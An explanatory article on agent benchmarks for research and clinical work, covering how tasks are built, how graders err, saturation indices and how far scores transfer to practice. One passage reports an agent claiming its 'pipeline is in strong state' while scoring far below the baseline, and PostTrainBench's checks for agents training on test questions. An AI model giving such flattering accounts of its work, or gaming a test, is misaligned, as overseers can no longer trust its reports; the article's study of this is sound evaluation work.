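# Realistic agent benchmarks for research and clinical tasks: what they measure and how far results transfer to practice

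## What a score on an agent benchmark claims

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to measure how well an AI agent carries out work. An *agent* is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools (such as a database search, a program or an order form) and reading the results. Research benchmarks set agents tasks such as reproducing the results of a published paper or repairing a fault in a piece of software. Clinical benchmarks have agents do a doctor's tasks in a copy of a patient record system, such as finding results, placing orders and writing notes. The score is usually a percentage. For instance, *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best of 12 models completed 46% of its clinical tasks at the first attempt.

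People act on benchmark scores. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for classifying a model by its systemic risk. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards institute NIST about its draft guidance, recommends them mainly because they may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but it acknowledges that they cannot meet every evaluation objective. How much a score can support depends on how the agent was run and graded, and a single task is enough to show the steps involved.

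### One small task, step by step

The following invented task is close to one in *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025). An agent is told to check a patient's latest potassium, order a replacement if it is below 3.5, and then write a note. The agent also receives the date and time, the hospital's codes for the blood test and the drug, and a dosing rule of 10 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit for amounts of dissolved salts) by mouth for every 0.1 the result is below 3.5.

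A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the *scaffold* or harness, shows it the instruction and the list of tools, extracts the tool calls from its text, runs them, returns the results, and ends the run when the model finishes or reaches a step limit. The calls go to the *environment*, the simulated or sandboxed workplace where the agent acts. In this example, the environment is a server with copies of patient records, which programs read and write through FHIR, the standard interface for health record systems. The agent searches for potassium and gets two results, 3.9 from last week and 3.1 from this morning. It uses this morning's value. The shortfall is 0.4, so it orders a dose of 40 mEq, adds two sentences to the chart and stops.

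The *grader* is the program, model or person that decides whether the agent did the task. A short program can check the order by querying the server for one new potassium prescription, for the right patient, at 40 mEq. The note is harder to grade because doctors would word it differently, so many benchmark builders have a second language model grade it against written criteria. In both cases, the grader should check the record rather than the agent's final message. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, when what counts is whether the reservation exists in the database. The guide also points out that a test of "an agent" tests the model and the scaffold together, which is easy to forget when a league table lists only model names.

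A multiple-choice question could test the same medicine by stating that a patient's potassium is 3.1 and asking how much replacement to give. The question supplies the right patient and the right result, a guess among five options succeeds one time in five, and marking means comparing two letters. In the record system, the agent can read last week's value, open the wrong chart, or order the correct dose twice, and an early mistake carries through to every later step. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) traces the difficulty of testing agents to two differences from a quiz. The test includes an environment and tools, which can themselves be faulty, and the agent produces unstructured work, such as a note or an edit to a program, which no answer key fully covers.

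### Why both fields moved on from quizzes

Developers began building agent benchmarks because question-and-answer tests no longer gave them much information. The standard test in medicine was MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from licensing exams, which Jiang and colleagues described as saturated by early 2025. Deborah Raji, who studies AI evaluation at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* that such questions do not indicate actual performance even for doctors. The same article cites a review of studies that evaluated language models in health care, which found that only 5% had used real patient data.

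HealthBench partly answered the complaint by using 5,000 open-ended health conversations and physician-designed grading criteria, but it still grades a model's written replies. Liu and colleagues object that the model uses no tools, opens no records and takes no actions. In Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025), Jonathan Chen, senior author on *MedAgentBench*, distinguishes chatbots, which "say things", from AI agents, which "can do things".

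Software benchmarks made the same shift a little earlier. Models quickly saturated HumanEval, a collection of short function-writing exercises, and attention moved to tests such as SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a real reported bug in a public Python project. In science, the worry was about what people inferred from quizzes, and Salaudeen and colleagues criticize grand claims about general reasoning that rest on graduate-level exam questions. Someone who answers such questions well may or may not be able to get a stranger's analysis code to run, so a benchmark has to include that task to measure it.

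### From a grade to a claim about work

Suppose the grader marks the potassium task as passed. A reader who concludes that the agent can handle potassium replacement on a ward is making three inferences, any one of which can be wrong even if the other two are right: that the correct order is in the record, that the agent put it there by reading the chart and applying the rule, and that it would do as well with live patients and staff.

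*Outcome validity* means that the grader reports a pass if and only if the agent did the task. SWE-bench Verified runs tests on the repaired code, but these can miss unusual cases, so a wrong repair may pass. Zhu and colleagues cite work that found such false passes on 5.2% of the tasks, and they report that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions are incorrect. Graders can also reject correct work. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published results. A researcher at Anthropic noticed that the grader was rejecting "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some results involved chance, so nobody could have reproduced them exactly. With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. Anthropic does not report how much of the gain came from the fixes and how much from the scaffold.

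An imperfect grader can shrink the gap between two agents' scores. Let p be the share of tasks an agent truly completes, f the share of failures that the grader passes by mistake, and m the share of successes that it wrongly rejects. The reported score is then p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f. With f at 10% and m at 5%, an agent that truly completes 30% of tasks scores 35.5%, and one that completes 95% scores about 91%. The real gap of 65 points shrinks to about 55 because the grader raises the weaker agent's score and lowers the stronger one's.

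*Task validity* means that an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability under test. A well-known failure comes from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules do not allow anyone to change, and the right response is to leave the booking alone. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. The potassium task would have the same flaw if every patient in the set had a normal result. The opposite flaw is a task that a capable agent cannot pass, for example because the instructions omit a file location that the grader relies on. In an audit of ten popular agent benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues found outcome validity flawed in seven and task validity flawed in seven.

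*Transfer* is the degree to which a benchmark result predicts results in real work, and it depends on the work in question. Psychologists who build tests have older names for parts of it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) uses "ecological validity" for a test's relevance to real-world settings, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) uses "predictive validity" for whether a score predicts performance in deployment.

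On a real ward, the patient with a potassium of 3.1 may have failing kidneys, which could make the standard dose dangerous, or a nurse may have given a dose ten minutes ago and not charted it yet. An agent that applies the written rule perfectly would pass every version of the test and could still do harm. Results can fail to carry over even from one test to another. According to Liu and colleagues, when AgentClinic replaced written exam cases with a simulated conversation in which the model had to question the patient to get the facts, diagnostic accuracy fell in some cases to a tenth of its former level. A score can also understate an agent's ability. According to Anthropic, Qodo, a company that makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because its single-step coding tests did not capture the model's gains on longer work.

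Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measured. In their example, a system's success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is decent evidence that it can also answer textbook questions in linear algebra, but poor evidence that it reasons like a human expert. Similarly, the potassium agent's success is better evidence that it could handle magnesium replacement in the same record system than that it could do the same work at a different hospital, where codes, drug lists and habits differ. The claim that it could work unsupervised needs still more evidence, which further potassium tasks could not provide, however many were added. A builder can find most faults of outcome and task validity by reading transcripts and trying to cheat the test, but showing transfer requires evidence from the workplace itself, which is often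 missing in medicine. Stanford Medicine (2026), introducing a report on the state of clinical AI, warned that many claims of physician-level performance rest on narrow or controlled tests without the uncertainty, incomplete information and complicated workflows of everyday care.

### What "realistic" can mean

Benchmark builders try to make scores a better guide to performance in real work by making their benchmarks realistic. "Realistic" can mean at least five different things, and a benchmark can be realistic in some of these ways but not others.

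An agent benchmark can be realistic in its source material, its tools and the length of its tasks. The tasks in *PhysicianBench* come from actual consultations between primary care doctors and specialists, though the builders de-identified the patient records and altered parts of them. The agent works through the same interface as commercial record software, and the tasks take 27 tool calls on average. *MedAgentBench* has equally genuine records and the same interface, but its tasks are shorter, with a limit of eight rounds and only a few needed.

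Realistic standards of judgement are harder to obtain. The test is whether people who judge such work for a living would accept it, and a suite of software tests is only a stand-in for the engineer who has to maintain the code. For research, the standard varies with the task. Anthropic notes that a market scan and a scientific report call for different ideas of thoroughness, and that experts may disagree about either one. Sources also differ on what to judge. Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026) argue in *How to benchmark medical AI agents* that benchmarks should assess clinical reasoning, process safety and resource use as well as the final output. Anthropic advises that for agents in general it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took, because agents find valid routes that nobody foresaw. Both positions have merit, but grading only the final record can miss unsafe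 steps. An agent that ordered 40 mEq of potassium before checking the patient's potassium level would still leave a perfect record, although few hospitals would accept that sequence.

Finally, almost every benchmark lacks real consequences. *MedAgentBench* tells the agent that an order succeeded but never saves it. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a later study that used the same environment, therefore treats the orders as proposals. *PhysicianBench* does save orders and grades the resulting record, but no pharmacist questions a dose and no patient takes it. Testing on copies rather than live systems keeps patients safe, but it also leaves out the people who catch or compound errors in a real hospital.

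Which of the five matters most depends on the claim. Testing whether an agent can navigate a record system requires real tools, but the patients can be invented. If the question is whether its treatment plans are sound, the test needs real cases and demanding judges, and the interface hardly matters.

### Why scores date within months

Even a well-made benchmark becomes less useful as agents improve. Anthropic defines *saturation* as the point at which an agent passes every solvable task, which leaves no room to show improvement. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) instead calls a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest the benchmark appears to allow. If the top models are indistinguishable but score well below that maximum, the paper calls this stagnation, which a new kind of model may end.

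Akhtar and colleagues measure crowding at the top of a benchmark by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get R, then computing exp(−R²). The resulting index runs from 0 to 1, and they count 0.7 or more as high saturation. Of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 reached that level, including 42.9% of those less than two years old. The exact count deserves some caution because the formula replaces the number of questions with its square root, to keep huge test sets from dominating. For an agent benchmark with 100 tasks, a best score of 90% and a fifth-best of 80%, the index is 0.67, which is nearly high, but with the ordinary standard error it would be 0.02. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the ordinary standard error, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, although the order from most to least saturated barely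 changed. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark on which every leading model scores about 30% can count as highly saturated.

When models saturate a benchmark, they have learned to do the task if the benchmark was valid, but may have converged on its quirks if it was not. Anthropic reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to over 80% in one year. According to Akhtar and colleagues, OpenAI has since reported that many of the tasks models still failed had tests that reject correct repairs, and that scores increasingly reflected exposure to the same projects in training. Near the top of the scale, some of the remaining failures are therefore grading errors, and a large improvement in ability may raise the score by only a point or two.

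A benchmark score can quickly go out of date, because it applies to one model in one scaffold at one time. In the original *MedAgentBench* study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score, about 70%. Within the year, co-author Kameron Black told Stanford HAI that newer models had shown a "surprising amount of improvement", especially once the team allowed for the error patterns seen in the first study. Later releases may overturn a claim that agents cannot do a task, since it holds only for the models and scaffolds people have tried, but they do not change the fact that a particular agent completed a particular task.

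## Making test tasks out of real research

Research seldom has a built-in standard for scoring an agent's work, so benchmark builders have to choose one. Most use a result from existing work, such as a figure in a published paper, the ranking from an old competition, or the best result so far on a standard dataset. That choice determines how much of the research the agent has to do, from rerunning someone else's analysis in the most restricted tasks to developing its own method in the most open ones.

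### Repeating a published analysis

In CORE-Bench, an agent receives the code and data behind a paper, gets the code to run and answers questions about the output. The benchmark has 270 tasks from 90 papers in social science, medicine and computer science, according to *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026). The work is realistic because old research code often depends on missing libraries or undocumented settings. But the agent doesn't choose the analysis, so if the original researchers made a statistical mistake, an agent that reproduces it passes. Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) already scores 95%, which also leaves CORE-Bench little room to separate new models.

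Rerunning the original code cannot show whether a finding is true. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) introduces ReplicatorBench, in which agents replicate studies from the social and behavioural sciences by testing the original claims on new data. The agent gathers information and registers an analysis plan in advance, as careful human replicators do. It then carries out the plan and interprets the result against the original claim. The benchmark grades the agent's answers, its reasoning and whether it kept to the plan. Some of the studies do not replicate; without them, an agent that always reported "confirmed" would get every conclusion right.

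Kon, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *EXP-Bench*, left more of the experiment open. From 51 AI papers they drew 461 tasks, each with a research question and incomplete starter code, and the agent had to design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and analyse the results. Scores on individual aspects, such as the correctness of the design, reached 20–35%, yet agents completed only 0.5% of the experiments in full. Four independent steps that each succeed 27% of the time would all succeed in about 0.5% of attempts, so the low total is compatible with middling ability at each step. The figure describes early agents and is now of historical interest only. (PaperBench goes further still and has agents reproduce whole papers without the original code.)

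### Competitions with a leaderboard

Kaggle is a website that hosts contests to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset. OpenAI's researchers turned 75 past contests into *MLE-bench*, which covers images, text, tables and time series. Unlike a replication, a contest lets competitors choose their own method.

*Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) explains that benchmark builders rerun a finished contest by splitting its training data into a new training set and a new private test set. A program scores the agent's predictions on the private set, compares the score with the human leaderboard and awards a bronze, silver or gold medal. The leaderboard provides a human comparison at no extra cost, but the comparison is only approximate because people earned their places on different test data.

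Results are usually reported as the share of contests in which an agent wins any medal. In the original study, the best set-up, OpenAI's o1-preview in a scaffold called AIDE, won medals in 16.9%. Steel.dev's *Coding agent benchmark*, an undated tracker, lists 77.8% for Disarray, an agent that combines four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *ScienceFlow* (August 2026) reported medals in 54 of the 75 contests, or 72%, counting every contest in which at least one of three runs won a medal. OpenAI's *MLE-bench* repository recommends averaging the medal rate over at least three runs, which would give ScienceFlow at most 72%.

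Other differences in procedure affect the score. *Praxist* (2026) compares several agents on the same hardware but keeps the results separate from the public leaderboard, whose entries follow different conventions. On MLE-bench Lite, the 22 easiest contests, *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) lists a public score of 80.3% for Famou-Agent 2.0 with Gemini 3 Pro as of June 2026. The paper's own agent, HASTE, won medals in 40.9% of those contests from a cold start and in 77.3% after several rounds of storing reusable skills. Reported alone, the 77.3% could easily be mistaken for a first-attempt result.

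Medals are also a coarse measure. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a contest about spotting cacti in aerial photographs in which 150 teams share a perfect score. Gold therefore requires exactly 1.0, and an agent that scores 0.99996 wins no medal. In the same paper's comparison on 17 contests, an agent built on AIDE won gold twice as often as an alternative, Fusion (11.8% of runs against 5.9%), but Fusion submitted valid solutions far more often and finished about 10 percentile points higher on average. Which agent is better depends on whether one wants occasional top results or steady ones, and ranking agents by medal rate favors occasional top results.

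### A paper with its method removed

A good empirical paper contains a problem, a way to measure success and a method that works. Removing the method leaves a research task with at least one known solution. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built five tasks this way in *ResearchGym*.

The researchers started with 1,387 papers that four AI conferences had selected in 2025 for talks or special mention. GPT-5, a language model, read each paper and recorded details such as whether the evaluation was objective, whether the code was public and how much graphics memory the experiments needed. The researchers checked 100 of these records by hand. They then used the records to filter out surveys, theory and analysis papers, papers without public code or data, and papers whose experiments needed more than 24 GB of graphics memory. From the remaining 90 papers, they chose five, looking for objective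 grading, room for inventive methods and manageable running times.

Next they deleted the published method from each paper's code but kept the datasets, the evaluation scripts and the *baselines*, the older methods that the paper had compared with its own. They put the deleted method back once to confirm that it still gave roughly the published scores in the new set-up. They also checked that the starter code ran and contained no hint of the method. The five tasks contain 39 sub-tasks. Those within a task usually apply the same method to different datasets, and one of them is the primary sub-task.

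One of the five papers is about tokenising materials science texts, which means cutting them into pieces before a language model processes them. For this task, the agent gets a folder with data loaders and working baselines. A short description gives the goal (better scores on 12 sub-tasks), the rules, the baseline scores and a results table with blanks for the agent's own method. The agent has 12 hours, one graphics processor (GPU) and $10 to spend on its own language model. It can download models and datasets and search the web, but the search tool has a cutoff of October 2024 and blocks 160 addresses connected with the five papers. It can also call the grading script during the run.

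The main score divides the agent's result by that of the withheld method, so 1.0 means the agent matched the published paper. This ratio can be misleading because an agent that submitted the best baseline unchanged would score 0.99 on the continual-learning task, where a model has to learn new material without losing the old. Garikaparthi and colleagues therefore also report how many runs beat the strongest baseline and the share of sub-tasks with a valid result.

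In the main experiment, GPT-5 ran each task three times in a scaffold the researchers wrote. The table shows results on the primary sub-tasks. Higher is better for all of them, and a run without a valid result counts as zero.

| Task | Measure | Mean of three runs | Best run | Best baseline | Withheld method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | Accuracy (%) | 30.75 | 80.42 | 86.75 | 88.01 |
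| Materials tokenisation | Micro-F1 (%) | 14.08 | 42.25 | 83.50 | 84.90 |
| Matching images and text | Image-to-text recall (%) | 37.42 | 58.95 | 60.65 | 63.35 |
| Explaining time-series predictions | CPD (A) | 0.329 | 0.589 | 0.448 | 0.463 |
| Explaining time-series predictions | CPD (Z) | 0.337 | 0.525 | 0.573 | 0.602 |
| Reinforcement learning | Average return | 580 | 1,407 | 3,395 | 4,102 |

Only one of 15 runs beat the baseline, on the task of explaining time-series predictions. Garikaparthi and colleagues report an 11.5% improvement for that run, the average of a 31% gain on one of the task's two measures and an 8% loss on the other. No run would have passed if runs had to beat the baseline on both measures. On the first measure, the agent also did better than the published method, using an approach the researchers judged new and complementary to it.

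The GPT-5 agent produced valid results for only 26.5% of sub-tasks on average. OpenAI's Codex scaffold, running GPT-5.2-Codex with twice the time and money, reached 63%, and Claude Code with Opus 4.5 reached 43%, but neither was reliable. All these models are now several generations old, so the one success in 15 describes earlier agents, though the logs of what went wrong may stay relevant for longer.

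Agents tended to settle on the first approach that ran. In more than 20 runs at continual learning, every method had a different name but combined small add-on weights with a penalty for changing whatever mattered to earlier material. Agents also changed several things at once, so it was impossible to tell what had helped, and started compute-heavy training before checking that the code was correct. One agent's training log stopped growing at 12:57. Over the next eight hours, the agent checked the file at least six times, noted that the timestamp was stuck, blamed buffering and kept waiting. Another agent wrote that its "pipeline is in strong state" when its average return was about 17, compared with the baseline's 3,395.

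More resources did not fix this. Progress levelled off after about nine hours, and another 12 hours and $10 did not improve the results. A tool for running experiments in parallel made things worse, in one case because the agent mistook empty logs for a sign that its jobs had failed and cancelled all three.

The researchers also ran the agent with a brief description of the withheld method's main idea, to test whether it lacked ideas or the skill to carry them out. It still didn't beat any baseline. They conclude that execution is the stronger bottleneck, but the results are more mixed. With the hint, the tokenisation score rose from 0.49 of the published result in the best unaided run to 0.83, so a lack of ideas had apparently limited the agent there. In reinforcement learning, the agent described the idea correctly, but the data generator it built never produced any data, and the score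 fell to 0.02.

### Beating a record, or a finished product

Unlike ResearchGym, AIRS-Bench gives agents no working code to start from. Lupidi and colleagues drew its 20 tasks from 17 machine-learning papers. Each task consists of a problem, a dataset and a metric, and the agent tries to beat the best published score. One task is to predict how closely two sentences are related in meaning, and the best published predictions have a correlation of 0.854 with the correct ratings. The agent has 24 hours on one GPU to write and train a model, and in most tasks it then submits predictions for a test set.

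In February 2026 the agents beat the best human result on four of the 20 tasks. That result is also out of date, since the language models behind the agents included GPT-4o and o3-mini, which were already old then. The best human results also vary in how hard they are to beat. The builders began their search with public leaderboards, and a record is easier to beat on a dataset that few people have worked on than on one that hundreds of groups have tried.

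*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) makes a more demanding comparison, between models trained by agents and models that companies have released. It tests post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. An agent receives a small base model, one target test, internet access and 10 hours on one GPU, and must build everything else itself. The benchmark pairs four base models with seven tests, which range from school arithmetic to health advice, for 28 combinations. A language model checks each run for violations such as training on the test questions, and any run that breaks the rules receives the base model's score.

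The overall score is a weighted average of the seven tests, with more weight on tests where the developers' own post-training improves scores less. Each test's weight is inversely proportional to the difference between the average score of the developers' post-trained versions and that of the base models. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions each carry between 22% and 23% of the weight. Function calling, in which a model must write a correct instruction to a piece of software, carries about 7%, because the developers' post-training raises the score from 1.5% to 85%.

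In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the official versions. Much of the agent's gain probably came from teaching the models to format their answers, since the base models reached 18.1% without training when the prompt included a few worked examples. Rank and colleagues therefore expected agents to reach around 30% fairly easily, but to need better methods to go higher.

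Agents have since passed that point. The later conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reported 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and 39.0% for a multi-agent system running on GLM-5.2. This system first searches a library of over 300 papers for training strategies and then changes one component at a time, which addresses two of the faults that Garikaparthi and colleagues found. The remaining gap to the official versions varies by task. The system scores 92% at function calling, above their 85%, but only 11% in competition mathematics, where they score 29%.

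Newer models can still use time poorly. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined six runs of one such model, Fable 5, on similar work. The best run scored 54.3% on a coding test, compared with 32.0% for Opus 4.6. In another run, the agent spent about 72% of its time finding out why training was slow. That left 83 minutes for training and evaluation, and the run produced no reliable gain.

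### Small tasks that call for judgement

Researchers also make decisions that never appear in a results table. In *Act As a Real Researcher*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) tried to capture some of these in AARRI-Bench, a set of 82 small tasks. The contributors, from undergraduate interns to senior PhD students, drew on their own frustrations with agents and looked for things that people find easy and agents get wrong.

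The tasks fall into four groups. "Context" tasks require judgement about the field, such as telling a real advance from work that merely caters to reviewers' tastes. "Mindset" tasks test whether an agent will disagree with a human instruction or recognise that a line of research is a dead end. The third group covers practical work, such as coding and setting up experiments, and the fourth covers cooperation with people and tools. Each task has its own test script, which checks whether the agent passed.

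The best result, from June 2026, is 68.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 in a minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. The same model scored 62.2% in the more elaborate Claude Code. With mini-SWE-agent, it scored higher on mindset tasks (76.9%) than on practical ones (57.1%), but the percentages imply that there are only 13 mindset tasks, so a single task moves that score by almost eight points. Because the contributors looked for agents' weak spots, the 68.3% does not estimate how much of an intern's work an agent could take over.

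### What a fixed metric leaves out

To score a task automatically, a builder has to know in advance what will count as success, which limits the research that can become a test task. Garikaparthi and colleagues left out theory, proofs and analysis because judging such work is subjective and requires experts. AIRS-Bench includes only problems that have a dataset and a metric. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own AI engineering benchmark gives o1-preview top marks*, OpenAI acknowledges that MLE-bench concentrates on clear problems, clean data and simple metrics, while real problems are often less well defined.

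Tasks made from real research leave out the choice of question. Someone at Kaggle or in a university has already decided that the problem is worth solving, which was often the hardest part. The agent also doesn't decide what evidence would settle the question. ResearchGym gives it the paper's own evaluation script, whereas researchers spend much of their time arguing about whether a measure captures what they care about. Even the 11.5% improvement described above depends on someone's decision to average two measures that pointed in opposite directions.

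The benchmarks also don't test whether an agent can recognize that a whole project should stop. They do test whether it can give up one approach for another, often with poor results. Suppose an agent shows after four careful hours that a whole family of methods will never beat the baseline. A supervisor might be grateful for the months saved, but the grader records the same failure to beat the baseline as it would for an agent whose code crashed. Unlike a researcher, the agent can also assume that a better method exists, because every ResearchGym task comes from a paper whose method worked.

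ReplicatorBench and AARRI-Bench recover part of this, since an agent can pass by reporting that a finding does not hold or that a direction leads nowhere. However, they can score such reports only because someone had already established which findings do not hold and which directions lead nowhere. In shadow evaluations, an agent works on the question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result. These evaluations do not use a fixed metric, but they take up experts' time.

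*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 36 tasks with fixed metrics. Each task started from a working but deliberately inefficient program or model that the agent had to improve. The study kept the best of three attempts for every model and task, 252 solutions in all, and language-model judges rated only three as novel approaches. Li and colleagues conclude that current agents work more like "engineering optimizers" than like independent researchers. The results support this well as a description of what the agents did, but they are weaker evidence of what agents can do, because the score depended only on improvement, and adapting a known technique is usually the quickest way to improve something. A human engineer given the same 2 to 12 hours might well have done the same.

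A good reply to this complaint is that much real AI development consists of improving a fixed metric. Lupidi and colleagues say that benchmarks largely drive progress in machine learning. Rank and colleagues chose post-training partly because standard tests measure its gains directly. People who train language models spend much of their time lowering prediction error, raising test scores and cutting running costs, and a task with a fixed metric closely resembles that work. RE-Bench is based on the same idea and includes 71 human attempts at seven such problems.

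The best agents have caught up with strong human-made solutions on this kind of work. *Singularity-Bench* (November 2026) reported results for 11 agents on six tasks in building AI systems. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code beat the human baseline on five and roughly matched it on the sixth, post-training, scoring 0.533 against 0.539. In pre-training, the stage in which a model first learns from large amounts of text, the agent reached a perplexity of 12.77, compared with 14.17 for the human baseline. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. If an AI company's progress depends mainly on work like this, its managers have reason to take these scores seriously, even though the agents did not choose the research questions.

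The reply applies less well when people must first decide what to optimise. In one of Rank and colleagues' examples, an agent trained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, to score 89% on function calling, while Google's own version scored 67%. But Google's team was building a general assistant that also had to converse, reason, write in several languages and behave safely, so it had to decide how much of one ability to give up for another. PostTrainBench gives agents one target test per run, so they don't have to make that decision.

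## Making test tasks out of clinical records

A hospital's record system already contains most of what a clinical task needs: test results, diagnoses, doctors' notes and a way to enter new orders. Benchmark builders copy these records, de-identify them and load them onto their own server. Since early 2025, the tasks have expanded from looking up one result to handling a specialist's consultation, reading scans and appealing an insurer's refusal to pay.

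### Reading and writing through FHIR

FHIR, the interface in the potassium example, divides a record into structured documents called resources. A blood test result or a blood pressure reading is an Observation, a diagnosis is a Condition, a prescription is a MedicationRequest, and a referral or an order for a scan is a ServiceRequest. Programs fetch and add resources by sending requests over a network, as a browser does when it fetches a page or submits a form.

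A read request, or GET, names a type of resource and some filters, and it doesn't change the record. Jiang and colleagues show a *MedAgentBench* run in which the agent has to find the record number of Kevin Vasquez, born on 19 November 1953. The name is invented, but the record comes from a real patient. The agent sends a GET for Patient resources with that name and birth date, the server returns the match, and the agent copies out the number.

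A write request, or POST, contains a complete new resource. To order potassium, the agent sends a MedicationRequest with the patient's number, the drug's code and the dose. The server stores it, and a later GET can retrieve it. The server may reject an order with a missing field, but it checks only the format, so it would accept a correctly formatted order for a tenfold overdose.

A test server can stand in for a hospital's system because most commercial record software supports the same standard, FHIR. *MedAgentBench* and *PhysicianBench* both run on HAPI, an open-source FHIR server, and requests that work there should in principle work in a hospital. But Jiang and colleagues warn that the *MedAgentBench* server has no enterprise logging or security, so the agent never has to log in or deal with a permission it lacks. FHIR also leaves much of the vocabulary to each hospital, so the instructions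 in *MedAgentBench* have to tell the agent that this hospital files magnesium under "MG" and blood pressure under "BP".

### Short errands in a copied record

Earlier tests only required models to read the record. In EHRSQL, one of the first tests listed in *CliniCARE-Bench*'s (2026) history of the field, a model turns clinicians' questions into database queries, and some questions have no answer in the database. *MedAgentBench* added tasks in which the agent places orders. Two internal medicine physicians wrote its 300 tasks, half of which require the agent to change the record as well as read it. The records come from 100 Stanford patients who all had a sodium test ordered on the same morning in November 2023. They contain about 785,000 entries from the previous five years.

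*MedAgentBench* never saves the agent's orders because saved orders would have forced the researchers to restart the server for every task, and the server takes about 90 seconds to start. Instead, they checked the contents of each order with hand-written rules.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which led in early 2025 with 69.7%, got every one-step task right but only 23% of those with three or more steps. Liu and colleagues, who built *PhysicianBench*, describe the tasks as mostly single-step. But the percentages Jiang and colleagues report by difficulty imply a more even mix of 90 one-step, 120 two-step and 90 longer tasks.

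The 2025 scores partly measured whether a model kept to a strict output format, which has little to do with medicine. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced invalid requests in 54% of cases, and it tended to wrap its requests in code formatting that the instructions forbade. Other models answered "The last HbA1C value is 5.4%" when the task required only the number.

Models have since come close to the maximum score. *Cura 1T* (2026), a July report on a health-care model, gives 94.0% for that model and 93.7% for the best general-purpose model it compared. The developers had trained their model on synthetic examples of the same kinds of order, so its score shows what targeted training can achieve. Before that training, the model often chose the right action but sent an order that the server rejected because a field was missing or a code was wrong. An intermediate version's score rose from 84.7% to 97.3%,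 partly because the developers fixed a bug in their evaluation set-up. According to *GRASP* (2026), a second version of *MedAgentBench* adds multi-step decisions, coordinated orders and safety protocols.

### A specialist's consultation as a task

*PhysicianBench*, from May 2026, builds its tasks from electronic consultations, or e-consults, in which a primary care doctor sends a question to a specialist, who reads the patient's record and writes back with advice on tests, treatment or referral. Liu and colleagues collected 185 such cases at Stanford and kept those that needed at least two steps of reasoning and several kinds of data. They turned these into 100 tasks in 21 specialties, changing some cases so that the agent plays a role other than the consulted specialist.

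The researchers then disguised the patients by shifting dates, inventing names and addresses, and adding random noise to numerical results within clinically plausible limits. They also deleted some diagnoses and drugs and inserted plausible but irrelevant ones, so that an agent could not guess the target condition from the pattern of entries in the record. A language model inside Stanford's secure network removed identifying details from the notes and reworded them. These changes leave traces, such as a blood glucose of 113.76, which is more precise than laboratories normally report. The changes could also make the specialist's original advice wrong, so reviewers had to check the solution against the altered record.

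Each task has an instruction, a patient record, a summary of the correct solution and a set of separately graded steps called checkpoints. A language model helped draft this material, and 11 physicians reviewed it in sessions of about 20 minutes per task. Another language model turned their comments into edits, and the physicians approved or rejected each edit. Tasks needed at least two rounds of review on average.

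Nine of the 11 reviewers work in internal medicine, which seems narrow for 21 specialties. Liu and colleagues reply that a board-certified specialist had already answered each case, so the reviewers only had to confirm that the task reflected that answer faithfully and safely. This is a reasonable way to catch drafting errors, but it bases the standard for each task on one specialist's opinion, so an agent that follows a different school of thought may fail.

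In one published task, the agent plays an endocrinologist whose patient, a 69-year-old woman, has adrenal glands that make too little cortisol. She has written to report tiredness, loss of appetite, unstable blood pressure and a racing heart. The agent has to work out whether her hydrocortisone dose is adequate, adjust it if necessary, refer her to a cardiologist and save a management plan. It has 14 tools: nine send GET requests for different parts of the record, four send POST requests (for prescriptions, referrals and tests, appointments, and messages), and one saves a file.

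Every task gets a fresh copy of the server, which stores the agent's orders. For one of this task's six checkpoints, a program searches the server after the run for the cardiology referral, ignoring anything dated before the task began. For another, a program and a language model together check that the agent found the important data. A language model grades the other four against written criteria: the assessment of the dose, the new dose, the plan in case the patient does not improve, and the completeness of the final document. Liu and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent passes every checkpoint, so the overall score is much lower than the share of checkpoints passed.

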